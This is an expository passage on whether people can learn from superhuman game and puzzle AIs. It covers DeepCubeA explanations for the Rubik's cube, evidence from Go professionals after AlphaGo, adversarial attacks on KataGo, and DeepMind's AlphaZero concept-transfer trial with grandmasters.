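The solutions do contain some patterns that people can recognise, such as the conjugate, in which a player makes a turn, then a different one, and then undoes the first, as in R U R′. Conjugates help to move particular pieces without disturbing others. Agostinelli and colleagues found that they made up 13.1 per cent of all runs of three turns in DeepCubeA's solutions, compared with 9.2 per cent in those of Rokicki's solver, although nobody had taught DeepCubeA the technique. But the researchers found the pattern by counting, and a learner who knows that conjugates are common still doesn't know when to use one.

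They also tested DeepCubeA on mirror images of the same cubes. The mirror image of a solution always solves the mirrored cube, but DeepCubeA gave the mirrored solution only 58 per cent of the time. Rokicki's solver did so 75 per cent of the time, so in some cases DeepCubeA may just have chosen a different solution that was equally good. A person who had learned a general method could still use it on every mirrored cube.

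### Short solutions and teachable ones

Each stage of the beginner's method (cross, corners, then the other layers) ends in a pattern that is easy to recognise. The white cross, for example, consists of the four edge pieces that belong around the white centre.

The stages also let the learner ignore most of the cube. Only four pieces matter while making the cross. The first can be in any of 12 places, in either of two orientations, which gives 24 possibilities. The second then has 22, the third 20 and the fourth 18, for a total of 190,080 arrangements. That is too many to memorise, but far fewer than the whole cube's 4.3 × 10¹⁹, and a beginner can place the pieces one at a time.

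The later stages take more moves because the learner has to protect the finished pieces. Agostinelli, Mavalankar and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Children's New Learning Partner*, give the sequence R F D F′ D′ R′, where D turns the bottom face. It rearranges three edge pieces in the last layer and leaves the other two layers intact. The sequence is a long conjugate, since it begins with R and ends by undoing it. Most of its six turns disturb finished pieces or put them back.

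*Student Engagement in AI-Assisted Complex Problem Solving* (Vancore, Ocumpaugh and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a count of the moves that different methods needed to solve one scrambled cube. A beginner's method took 216 moves, a layer-by-layer method 111, and a computer method devised by Herbert Kociemba 21. The numbers would differ for another scramble, but a tenfold gap is unlikely to be an accident. Skilled people don't need short solutions to be fast. Nearly 100 competitors have solved a cube in under five seconds. DeepCubeA's superhuman ability is to solve the cube in very few moves, which is of little use to most learners.

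A teachable method uses extra moves so that people have less to remember. It takes every scramble through the same few stages, so a small set of sequences works for all of them. A program searching for a short solution can take any route, but the best route for one scramble may be no help with the next.

Computers can find teachable sequences if programmers ask for them. In *Efficient Black-Box Planning Using Macro-Actions with Focused Effects* (2020), a program looked for sequences that changed as little of a puzzle as possible. One sequence it found for the cube swapped three edge-corner pairs while keeping each pair together. The researchers judged that such sequences were often easy to interpret and resembled those of human experts. The sequences also worked about as well for reaching 100 randomly chosen goal patterns as for reaching the solved cube. However, the researchers did not test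 whether learners found them easy.

### A plan that a person and a program revise together

Agostinelli's remedy was to make DeepCubeA work in stages too, with a person helping to choose them. *Designing Children's New Learning Partner* sets out how this would work for a student:

1. The student proposes a plan as a series of partly coloured cubes. Grey stickers can be any colour, so a cube with only the white cross filled in means "make the cross and ignore the rest".
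2. The program tries to get from each stage to the next, and reports which steps it managed.
3. The student changes the plan or asks the program for suggestions, which may be new stages or new sequences of turns.
4. They repeat this until they have a plan that works and that the student understands.

The program suggests an extra stage by looking for types of position that often occur in its successful attempts. If it can't get from stage 4 to stage 5, it can drop stage 5, try to reach stage 6 directly, and look for a replacement among the positions on the way.

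The student also needs to know which sequence to use at each point. The program would choose the sequence using a decision tree of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the first layer is complete or whether three edges are out of place. A student could answer the same questions by looking at the cube, and so follow the whole strategy without the network.

In February 2021, Agostinelli wrote that the algorithm could already assess a person's plan for the cube, recognise plans that did not work and find alternatives that did. But when the program fails to complete a step, the step may be impossible or the program may just lack the right sequence, so a student who took every failure as proof of impossibility would discard some good ideas.

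This remedy leaves the original network as opaque as before. Agostinelli and colleagues describe DeepCubeA as a special case of their scheme, in which the plan has only one stage, the solved cube, and the only sequences are single turns. Adding stages produces a different, more readable strategy, which may explain very well how to solve a cube but doesn't show how DeepCubeA found its 21-move solution. The scheme also starts from a person's idea of a sensible plan. People have had good plans for the cube for decades, but on a problem that nobody understands, the first plan might be useless, and success would depend heavily on the quality of the program's own suggestions.

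### Goals and estimates written as rules

The group's later papers made more of the system understandable, one part at a time. In *Explainable Pathfinding for Inscrutable Planners with Inductive Logic Programming*, Agostinelli, Panta and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to score how simple an explanation is, so that a computer could search for simpler ones. They demonstrated it on a version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 27 positions, and only discussed how to extend it to the cube.

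In *Specifying Goals to Deep Neural Networks with Answer Set Programming* (2024), Agostinelli, Panta and Khandelwal let people write goals as logical rules. Under one rule, a face has a cross of a given colour if exactly four edge pieces show that colour on it. To train the network, the program made random moves from a starting position, then randomly deleted some of the facts about the position it reached. The network learned to estimate the distance to the nearest position that matched the remaining facts. It could then aim for a pattern it had never seen in training.

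The new version still solved all 1,000 test cubes, but it found a shortest solution for only 35 per cent of them, down from 60.3 per cent. A general-purpose planning program solved none in the 200 seconds allowed. In another test, with a smaller search, the new version reached a cross on all six faces in an average of 13.1 moves, compared with 24.4 for the fully solved cube. Some patterns were harder. For a cup shape on four faces, the program tried an average of 42.5 versions of the goal before finding one it could reach, and the search took about six minutes.

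A person can therefore read the goal and change it without retraining the network. But the route is still a list of turns selected using an unreadable estimate. The same is true of the 2025 follow-up, *A Conflict-Driven Approach for Reaching Goals Specified with Negation as Failure*, in which Agostinelli found shorter routes to goals that include conditions a position must not meet.

Panta, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) went further in *Inductive Logic Programming for Heuristic Search* and replaced the network's estimate with rules. They used the 8-puzzle, which has eight sliding numbered tiles on a three-by-three grid and only 181,440 solvable positions. For each number of moves, their program learned rules to recognise positions at least that many moves from solved. The estimate for a position is the largest number whose rules it satisfies.

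The simplest of these rules is that if any tile is out of place, at least one move remains. Another is that if the top row is complete, at least twelve moves remain, even though a finished row looks like progress. The empty space belongs in the top row, so a player who still has to rearrange the other tiles must break up that row to do it. Taken literally, the second rule also covers the solved puzzle, where no moves remain, but a person can easily add that exception.

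The readable set came from samples of 100 positions. Larger samples generally gave more accurate estimates, but samples of 500 or more also produced about 1,100 new rules, far more than anyone would want to learn. With samples of 2,000, the program found a shortest solution about four times in five, but took more than a minute on average to solve such a small puzzle. Panta and colleagues did not test whether people could learn from either set. They cited earlier trials of logical rules, including the family-tree experiment in the previous section, as grounds for thinking that people could.

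The university web page *Forest Agostinelli* still lists explainable AI and the discovery of new knowledge among the aims of Agostinelli's group. The group's August 2026 paper on the cube, *GPU-Accelerated A* Search with Deep Neural Network Heuristics* (Soltani and Agostinelli, 2026), is about speed. It describes how running the whole search on a graphics processor made it about twelve times faster.

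### What learners gained

The teaching side of the project became ALLURE, a tutor with an animated cube and a chatbot, intended for children. Lakkaraju, Hassan and colleagues demonstrated it in the paper *ALLURE* in 2022. DeepCubeA supplies examples of how to reach a stage of the solution, and a second program looks for short logical rules that fit them. Templates then turn the rules into ordinary sentences. In the demonstration, ALLURE showed how to complete a white cross with one edge piece out of place, using the turns D′, F′, R and F. It taught only the cross, and the researchers left studies with students for later.

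Vancore and colleagues reported a pilot study in 2025 with 31 university students. The students tried to make the white cross, and took a mental rotation test before and after using ALLURE. In this test, people look at a drawing of a solid object and pick out the same object shown from another angle. The average score rose from 0.58 to 0.63 out of 1.

This is weak evidence that ALLURE taught them anything. The rise was about a sixth of the spread (standard deviation) in the first scores, and people often do better on a test the second time they take it. The study had no comparison group to show how large that effect was. The students also made little use of the guidance. On average, they made 87 per cent of their turns outside the guided tasks and completed only about one of the two challenges they started.

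Students who concentrated on the challenges improved more than those who spent more time on the practice tasks. Vancore and colleagues suggest that working on challenging, AI-guided puzzles helped. But the students chose how to use the system, so the keener or more able ones may have chosen the challenges and would have improved anyway.

More importantly, the study did not measure whether students could make a white cross without help afterwards. None of the group's studies described here compared students who received the explanations with students who saw only the solutions, a comparison that Michie's highest grade requires. Even if the explanations had clearly helped students, this would not show that people can learn something new from DeepCubeA, because beginners' guides already teach the white cross.

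## Go after AlphaGo: what players learned from unexplained moves

Professional Go provides much better evidence about learning than the small pilot study of the cube tutor. More than a thousand professionals compete, and databases hold nearly all their important games. Since 2016, these players have had to deal with programs that play far better than any of them and give no reasons for their moves.

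Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Stones never move, but a player can capture a connected group by occupying every empty point next to it.

### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, and won four. Its 37th move in the second game was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone to press it towards the edge. Players usually do this on the fourth line from the edge, against a stone on the third, but AlphaGo did it on the fifth. Traditional teaching held that this let the opponent reply along the fourth line and secure too much territory underneath. Some commentators wondered at first whether the move was a mistake.

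AlphaGo won the game. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, a paper about teaching a chess program's ideas to grandmasters, gives move 37 as a prominent example of knowledge that only a machine had.

AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. The estimate came from a neural network trained on human games to predict which move a person would choose. It shows that the move was unusual, but a terrible move could have been just as unlikely. AlphaGo chose its moves by searching through possible continuations and estimating each player's chance of winning.

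The estimated chance of winning measures how good a position is, but it can mislead a learner because a strong move may not raise it. Suppose a program gives Black a 55 per cent chance because it has already found a strong move for Black. The estimate stays at 55 per cent if Black plays that move and falls if Black plays a weaker one. If estimates were perfect, a player's chances would rise only when the opponent made a mistake. A real program's estimate can also rise after a good move that the program had overlooked.

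In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) analysed the game with KataGo, a free program that is also superhuman. AlphaGo played Black and began with about a 40 per cent chance of winning, since White receives 7.5 points for moving second. Its chance rose most sharply at move 50, which Lee played, so the gain probably came from his mistake. A student who looked only for jumps in the estimated chance of winning could miss move 37. To find out what that move achieved, the student would have to try other moves in its place and compare the estimates, which nobody outside DeepMind could do with AlphaGo in 2016.

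### Better decisions and new moves

Shin, Kim, van Opheusden and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate the chance of winning after each of these moves and after the move the program would have played. They judged each decision by how far the first estimate fell below the second, with a smaller loss meaning a better decision. If the estimates were 49 and 52 per cent, for example, the professional had lost three percentage points.

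The researchers counted a move as novel if it had not followed the same earlier moves in any previous game. The earlier moves matter because almost every point on the board is an ordinary place for a stone in some game.

Professional Go players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played new moves more often, and those moves became associated with better decisions. The researchers suggest that the programs prompted players to break with tradition and explore. This is plausible, but the increase in novelty doesn't show that players were inventing the moves themselves, because a player who copies a new idea from a program can also produce a sequence that no professional has played before.

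The measure of quality has a similar weakness, because anyone who imitates the program will score well when the program is the judge, whether or not the moves help against a human opponent. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, checked this on Korean professional games. Winners lost an average of 3.43 percentage points per move and losers 3.88. The program's judgement is therefore related to who wins, though the difference is small compared with the variation from move to move.

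The change in openings was also smaller than players' talk of a revolution suggested. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) studied 118,348 games between people since 1600. The mix of first and second moves changed sharply in 2018, but the rate of change soon returned to its pre-AlphaGo level. Programs produced no new families of openings, whereas players in the 1930s had introduced many. Beheim points out that programs trained without human games arrived at openings much like those people already used. The traditional openings had been largely sound, and players mostly learned better ways to continue from them.

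### Watching moves and exploring variations

Players could study AlphaGo's moves long before they could use a program of similar strength. In May 2017, DeepMind released 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself, but not the program. Leela Zero, which anyone could download, followed in October. With a study tool such as Lizzie, a player could set up any position and see Leela Zero's preferred moves, its estimated chance of winning with each, and the continuation it expected. The player could then try a different move and see how much the estimate fell.

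Shin and two colleagues used this gap between the releases to test whether players could improve just by seeing an AI's moves. They used Leela Zero to rate about 1.3 million moves played by 357 Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020. The quality of play hardly changed in the 19 months after Lee's defeat. It improved markedly after Leela Zero came out, but only in the first 50 moves of the game.

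To check that access to the programs was the cause, they compared players who had access with players doing military service. South Korean men must serve for 18 to 24 months, and the conscripts had little time and no powerful computers for studying Go. The table shows the change in average loss per move, measured over the first 50 moves, for players with access minus the change for conscripts. A negative number means players with access improved more.

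| Period, compared with the time before AlphaGo | Extra change in loss (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 to October 2017 | −0.076 | 0.133 |
| October 2017 to March 2020 | −0.278 | 0.094 |

Only the later difference is statistically significant. Military service alone doesn't seem to explain it, because players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo, did no worse by this measure than those who didn't.

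Shin and colleagues conclude that professionals learned once they could observe the program's reasoning, and not from its moves alone. The evidence that they learned from the reasoning is fairly good, but the evidence that they didn't learn from the moves alone is weaker, because the early estimate is too uncertain to rule out an effect as large as the later one. Players had also had more time to absorb AlphaGo's ideas by the end of 2017. And conscripts missed their colleagues' discussions of the new moves as well as the software.

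The word "reasoning" could also mislead, because Lizzie displays part of the search but doesn't explain why one move is better than another. Studying AlphaGo's published games was like reading a record of someone else's experiments on Ashby's sealed device. Leela Zero let players run their own experiments. They could test a guess about why a move worked by changing one stone and looking at the new estimate.

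Fan Hui, a professional who played AlphaGo before Lee did, had some of this freedom earlier. Scientific American mentions that Fan improved after facing the program. This is weak evidence because, like Walter Browne's rematch against Belle, it concerns only one player.

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, put the turning point earlier, in February 2017, when an update made another public program, Leela, stronger than the best human players. They measured the first 30 moves of 24,973 games by 1,241 professionals from 2015 to 2019. Before the update, players lost an average of 2.47 percentage points per move. Afterwards they lost 0.756 points less, a reduction of about 30 per cent. Tournament rules forbid players to consult programs during a game, so their unaided play had improved.

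The two dates conflict less than they seem to. In a version of the analysis that allowed for gradual change, the gain was only about 0.2 points in the first quarter after Leela's update and then grew by about 0.12 points each quarter. Most of the gain therefore also came after Leela Zero's release.

It is less likely that players improved because they worked harder after Lee's defeat. That effect should have begun to show in 2016, and there is no obvious reason why harder work would help only in the opening. Better study tools are harder to rule out. Strong programs and convenient displays arrived at nearly the same time, and none of these comparisons show how much players would have learned from a strong program with a poor display.

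### Who gained most

Choi and colleagues divided the professionals at the median age of about 27 and found that the younger group improved by 0.20 to 0.27 percentage points more than the older group. They think younger players were more willing and better able to use the programs. But they didn't observe how much each player used them, so they can't say whether younger players learned more per hour of study or studied with the programs for longer.

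Players at every level benefited, but less skilled professionals improved more than the best ones, who were already closer to the program's standard.

*The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same researchers, reports what looks like the opposite. It studied corner patterns, the standard exchanges that players learn for the early part of the game, in nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. It defined a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner. The pattern that became most popular after 2017 had almost never occurred before, and soon accounted for 18.7 per cent of the total. By 2021, the ten most common patterns made up 66.8 per cent of those used by the top tenth of players, compared with 52.6 per cent for the bottom tenth.

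Choi and colleagues argue that a program that doesn't explain its choices is most useful to people who can work out the reasons for themselves. The results fit this argument, but they measure how often players used a pattern, not how well they understood it. The top players may have had stronger reasons to memorise the latest patterns, since their opponents would know them too. Both papers can be right, because weaker players can gain more in the quality of their moves while stronger players adopt the new patterns more thoroughly.

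Players' choices became more alike. For many years before 2017, the four most common patterns made up between 8 and 13 per cent of the total. Their share then rose to as much as 37 per cent.

### Memorised moves and understanding

Lee, who retired three years after losing to AlphaGo, thinks something has been lost. "If you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art," he says in Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026). According to the same article, Kim Chae-young, one of the top female players, had to start over when the programs arrived, and players found it hard to identify the new principles.

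Much of the evidence suggests that players were copying. After 2017, professionals were more likely to play the exact move that Leela Zero rated best. Younger players matched the program more often than older players did, but the gap shrank when the researchers also counted its second and third choices. Players also spent less time on the corner patterns and more on later moves, as one would expect if they had memorized the patterns.

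In the Korean games, play between moves 51 and 140 was no better after Leela Zero's release than before AlphaGo. By that stage two games are rarely alike, so players can't rely on memorised sequences. If the programs had taught them a deep general understanding of Go, these moves should have improved at least somewhat.

But memory is unlikely to account for the whole gain in the opening. The first seven moves alone allow about 94 quadrillion games, and even a well-known corner pattern works only if it suits the stones on the rest of the board. A player who has memorised a pattern still has to judge when to use it. Learners could not tell from DeepCubeA's list of turns when to use a sequence.

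The middle of the game may also have become harder. Cerioli and colleagues measured strategic tension, their term for how much the fates of different parts of the board depend on one another. They added stones at random to a position and used KataGo to see which groups and areas changed their prospects together. Tension is high when a single move can affect many of them. Professionals after 2016 played with more tension than earlier professionals, closer to the level of strong programs. If they were losing as many points per move as before, but in more complicated positions, they may have improved in a way the Korean comparison couldn't detect. Nobody in these studies measured both point loss and tension in the same games.

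AlphaGo can't be the whole cause of that change in style, because the rise in tension began around 2008, when the best Go programs were still much weaker than professionals. The rise was steepest, though, around AlphaGo's victory. Cerioli and colleagues connect its start with early programs such as Crazy Stone, but the only evidence is that the dates coincide. They have a good argument against general improvement as the explanation, since tension falls as players get stronger, from beginners up to the top amateur ranks. Professionals also still make more errors as the middle game goes on, while the programs' error rates stay low.

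All these studies rely on games in which players chose how to play. Game records can show that professionals improved after gaining access to programs, but not how much of what they learned was reasons and how much was habit. A direct test of understanding would need a trial like the ones for Michie's highest grade, with one group of professionals exploring positions in a program and another seeing only its moves.

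### A weakness in superhuman programs

Using a program to grade human moves assumes that the program is right. In ordinary professional games it is a far better judge than any person, but in some positions it is badly wrong. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings by leading KataGo into serious blunders, without playing good Go itself.

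The main weakness involved groups of stones that form a large ring. KataGo could rate such a group as safe while the opponent gradually surrounded it, and detect the danger only when it was too late to save the stones. A person who understands capture can easily see the threat. The method also worked against other superhuman programs that the attacking program had never trained against.

The weakness was simple enough for people to understand and exploit once they knew where to look. The attacking program gave no reasons for its moves, but after studying its games, human experts could consistently beat superhuman programs without a computer's help. One of them was Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors. Their wins are unusually clear evidence that people learned a reusable method from a black box, because nobody could win such games by accident and the players did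 not need to copy an exact sequence of moves.

Nobody had noticed from KataGo's play that it had failed to learn something so basic about capture, even though its weights were public and professionals studied with it every day. In the positions that players normally reach, its moves agreed with a correct understanding of capture, and people reasonably took this as a sign that it had one. The two XOR networks in the first section likewise agree on all four of the usual inputs, and only an unusual input shows that they compute different things.

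Repairs have only partly worked. KataGo's developer added examples of the attack to its training, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker still won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 version. The developer added more examples in February 2024. Another attacker, which used a larger, oblong ring, still won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo's search made 65,536 visits to positions before each move. The attacks had become less reliable, but KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring, not the general rule that would cover them all.

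## AlphaZero's chess ideas, extracted and taught to four grandmasters

Go professionals could study only a program's moves and estimates, and had to look for the principles themselves. In chess, researchers at Google DeepMind tried to do part of that work for the players. They searched inside the superhuman program AlphaZero for ideas that people don't use, picked positions that illustrated each idea, and gave the positions to four world-class grandmasters to study. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues first reported the experiment in a 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. *PNAS* published the final version in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

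### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search called Monte Carlo tree search. The network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the game's result (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). The search tries out sequences of moves, uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches, and keeps revising which moves to try next.

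The network starts with random weights and never sees a human game. AlphaZero plays against itself, and training adjusts the network to predict both the result of each game and the move probabilities from the search. *Learning to Play* describes this as a loop in which the search produces high-quality examples, the network learns from them, and the improved network guides the next round of games. McGrath and colleagues ran the loop for a million training steps, with 4,096 positions in each.

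A player can see AlphaZero's move probabilities, its estimate of the position and the lines its search examined, but no explanation of what a move is for. The network passes each position through about twenty layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, and one of the last layers produces 16,384 of them. Any chess idea the network contains must be somewhere in these lists.

### Human concepts in the network

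McGrath and colleagues began with ideas that people already have, and defined each one as a small program that takes a position and returns a number. One of the simplest returns 1 if the player to move has both bishops, and 0 otherwise. Others came from the formulas that an older chess program, Stockfish 8, used to score things like king safety and threats.

To look for a concept in a layer, the researchers fitted a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the layer's activations, to predict the concept's value in up to 100,000 positions from human games. They then tested the probe on 30,000 other positions. If a probe works on the trained network but fails on one with random weights, training must have made the network compute something related to the concept.

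Many concepts passed this test. Probes for them often did badly until about 32,000 training steps, and then improved quickly. The researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from the difference in the two sides' pieces alone. After 128,000 steps, the best prediction gave the pieces values close to those beginners learn.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, compared games between versions from different stages of training before he saw the other results. He thought the version from 16,000 training steps misjudged the value of the pieces, while the one from 32,000 steps understood it well. Later versions mainly became better at judging attacks on the king. This roughly matches the measurements, in which piece values also came before king safety.

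A probe finds only a correlation, so it doesn't show that AlphaZero uses the concept to choose moves. Most probes stopped improving about halfway through the network. The researchers also split the activations of later layers into recurring patterns, without looking for any particular concept, and could not explain most of the patterns. They ended the paper by asking whether people could learn something new from the network, beyond finding their own knowledge in it.

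### What only the machine represents

Schut and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier paper, took up that question. They picture what machines represent (M) and what people represent (H) as two overlapping circles. The overlap, M ∩ H, includes the value of a queen. H − M is what only people represent, and M − H is what only machines represent. Their best-known example of M − H is AlphaGo's move 37. They claim that M − H also exists in chess, and that people can learn some of it.

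The researchers' evidence that AlphaZero has chess knowledge humans lack comes from comparing its games with grandmasters' games. They ran positions from both through AlphaZero's network and counted how many independent directions the activations covered, a number called the rank. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games covered 7,857. The raw positions do not explain the difference, since their rank was slightly lower for AlphaZero's games (728 against 730).

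This shows that AlphaZero's games produce activations that human games don't, but the extra directions could come from odd positions as well as from useful ideas. The researchers used the ranks to choose which layers to search, but they needed other tests to decide whether what they found was worth teaching.

The researchers could not search with ordinary probes, because a probe can only detect a concept that someone has already defined, and nobody can define an idea that people lack. Their method therefore had to work without human labels. *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, connects this approach with researcher Collin Burns's argument that such methods should still work on superhuman systems.

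### A concept as a direction

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps someone solve a task and contains nothing irrelevant. They assume that the network represents each concept as a direction, which is a list with one weight for each activation in a layer. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. They accept that this method will miss any concept the network represents in a more complicated way.

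To find a direction, they compare lines of play from AlphaZero's search. From any position, the search settles on one line, a sequence of moves for both sides, and rejects others. If a concept motivated the choice, its score should be higher along the chosen line than along the rejected ones. For one concept in one layer, the problem is then:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t, j) for all t ≤ T and j ≤ T − 5

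- v is the list of weights that represents the concept.
- ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights' sizes, ignoring minus signs. Keeping it small pushes most weights to zero, so the concept depends on few activations.
- z⁺(t) is the list of activations after t moves of the chosen line.
- z⁻(t, j) is the list after t moves of a rejected line that leaves the chosen one at move j.
- The dot means "multiply the matching numbers and add the results".
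- T is the length of the lines. Rejected lines generally have to branch off at least five moves before the end, so that there is enough play to compare.

Suppose a layer had only three activations, with these invented values.

| Moves played | Chosen line | Rejected line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 5, 1 | 3, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 4, 6, 2 | 3, 3, 3 |

The weights 0, 1, 0 score the chosen line at 5 and then 6, and the rejected line at 1 and then 3, so they satisfy both inequalities. The weights 1, 0, 0 fail because 2 is less than 3. As written, three zeros would also satisfy the formula, and they have the smallest possible sum but represent nothing. A working program has to exclude them, for example by requiring the chosen line to outscore the rejected line by at least 3. The best weights in this example are then exactly 0, 1, 0.

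Some plans are good because they prevent something, such as the loss of a piece. For these, the researchers reverse the inequality, requiring the concept to be weaker along the chosen line. They also ignore pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since its choice between them may have been arbitrary.

A program that can adjust 16,384 weights to satisfy far fewer inequalities will nearly always find a direction that works, even if that direction fits a single position by accident. Most of the candidate directions were therefore useless, and the researchers needed a way to discard them.

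### Filtering for ideas that are teachable and new

For each candidate, Schut and colleagues looked for other positions whose chosen and rejected lines satisfied the same inequalities. They call these positions prototypes. In one prototype, most players as White would capture on h5 with a rook and keep attacking the black king. AlphaZero instead moves the queen back to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board, the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

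They then tested whether the prototypes could teach another network. The student had to understand chess without knowing the concept, so they used a version of AlphaZero from partway through its training. They chose the latest version that picked the same move as the finished program on fewer than a fifth of the concept's prototypes. The test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

The researchers trained the student to copy AlphaZero's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then tested it on the rest. Another student, trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison, improved much less. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the first student performed as well on the concept as AlphaZero had after between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play.

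The student trained on the prototypes also did better on random positions than the student trained on random positions. The prototypes may therefore be good chess lessons in general, which makes it harder to tell whether a student has learned one particular idea from them.

The researchers next checked whether the ideas were new. They had already restricted the search to positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was 75 points ahead on the Elo scale of playing strength, enough to score about 61 per cent against the weaker one. AlphaZero had probably learned the ideas in these positions late.

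To compare the ideas with human play, the researchers tried to rebuild each concept's weights by combining basic directions from human games, then by combining the same number from AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the teachability filter. At these rates, out of 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the teachability filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

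An idea counts as "new" here if human games represent it less well than AlphaZero's games do. A grandmaster might know such an idea well but consider it too risky to play.

### The trial with grandmasters

The four grandmasters were in the top 0.004 per cent of internationally ranked players, and each was a current or former holder of a world championship title. The trial had three phases:

1. The grandmasters solved puzzles, which were prototypes of the concepts.
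2. They saw the same puzzles again with the lines that AlphaZero had chosen.
3. They solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

Each player worked on three or four concepts, usually with four puzzles per concept in each phase, and no two players had the same set. That makes 36 to 48 puzzles each, counting the repeats in phase 2. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last phases at random. They never told the players what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

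| Grandmaster | Before (phase 1) | After (phase 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The 2023 preprint gave the fourth player's final score as 44 per cent, and the published table still lists a gain of 6 points. Both figures would fit 7 correct answers out of 16. Together the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

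### A queen sacrifice and a rejected pawn move

On one concept, a grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles in phase 1 and two of four in phase 3. In one of the puzzles the player missed in phase 1, White is about to make the ninth move. The grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural square. AlphaZero put the bishop on g5 and retreated it to e3 only after Black attacked it by moving a pawn to h6. Both routes lead to the same position with Black to move, except that AlphaZero's leaves the black pawn on h6.

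That pawn matters a few moves later in AlphaZero's line, when White gives up the queen, which players count as nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. White is still better because the pawn on h6 makes Black's king vulnerable, but would be lost without that pawn.

This is a good explanation of the move, but AlphaZero supplied only the line of play. Schut and colleagues wrote the explanation, and the grandmasters also had to put the ideas into their own words.

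In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero moves the queen to d2. In one continuation, it sacrifices the pawn in front of its own king five moves later to open the position. The grandmaster called the queen move useful but the plan behind it "not natural". Schut and colleagues think both puzzles use tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term or preventive purposes, often while improving the position of the pieces. This would describe many good chess moves, and they concede that it is not immediately clear what the examples have in common. They also measured how the concept related to ones people had already named, and found links to space (control of territory) and to recapturing pieces.

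Nobody could state the chess concept as precisely as the counter game's rule, "leave a multiple of three". The grandmaster's improvement may show that people can learn such an idea without being able to define it, or it may have another cause.

The preprint also includes a concept that the player did not learn. AlphaZero's moves for this concept included the pawn advances g4 and a4, and a grandmaster described g4 as "practically definitely a wrong move". If g4 was a strong move, one of the best players in the world mistook it for an error, as some commentators did with move 37.

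The objection may still have been sensible for a human player. AlphaZero trains to play as well as possible, while people must also consider time, energy and their opponent's limits. A move that wins only with perfect play afterwards may be bad advice for someone who won't find the follow-up. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) therefore proposes a way to choose chess advice that doesn't assume the recipient will play perfectly.

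If the grandmasters disagreed with one of AlphaZero's moves during the trial, they could not try their own move and see how AlphaZero would reply. Schut and colleagues suggest that a later trial should let players do this, as Go professionals could with Leela Zero.

### How much the trial proves

The student networks had a comparison group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, but the grandmasters had no such group. This matters because AlphaZero's solutions tend to be surprising. After seeing a dozen of them, a player might learn only that the natural move is usually wrong in this test, and look for a stranger one in phase 3. The player's score would then rise even without any understanding of the concepts.

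Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but reply that top players already routinely look for unusual ideas, so the puzzles should influence them less than they would influence weaker players. That is reasonable, but it is a guess about the size of the effect. If another group of grandmasters studied random AlphaZero positions and then took the same final test, the difference between the groups would measure it.

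Chess researchers have made stricter comparisons using simpler material. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes an experiment on forks and pins, two basic tactics. Learners received recommended moves with no explanation, a placebo explanation, or an explanation they could act on. The researchers wrote the explanations, so the experiment tested the value of a good explanation but did not test whether a machine could supply one.

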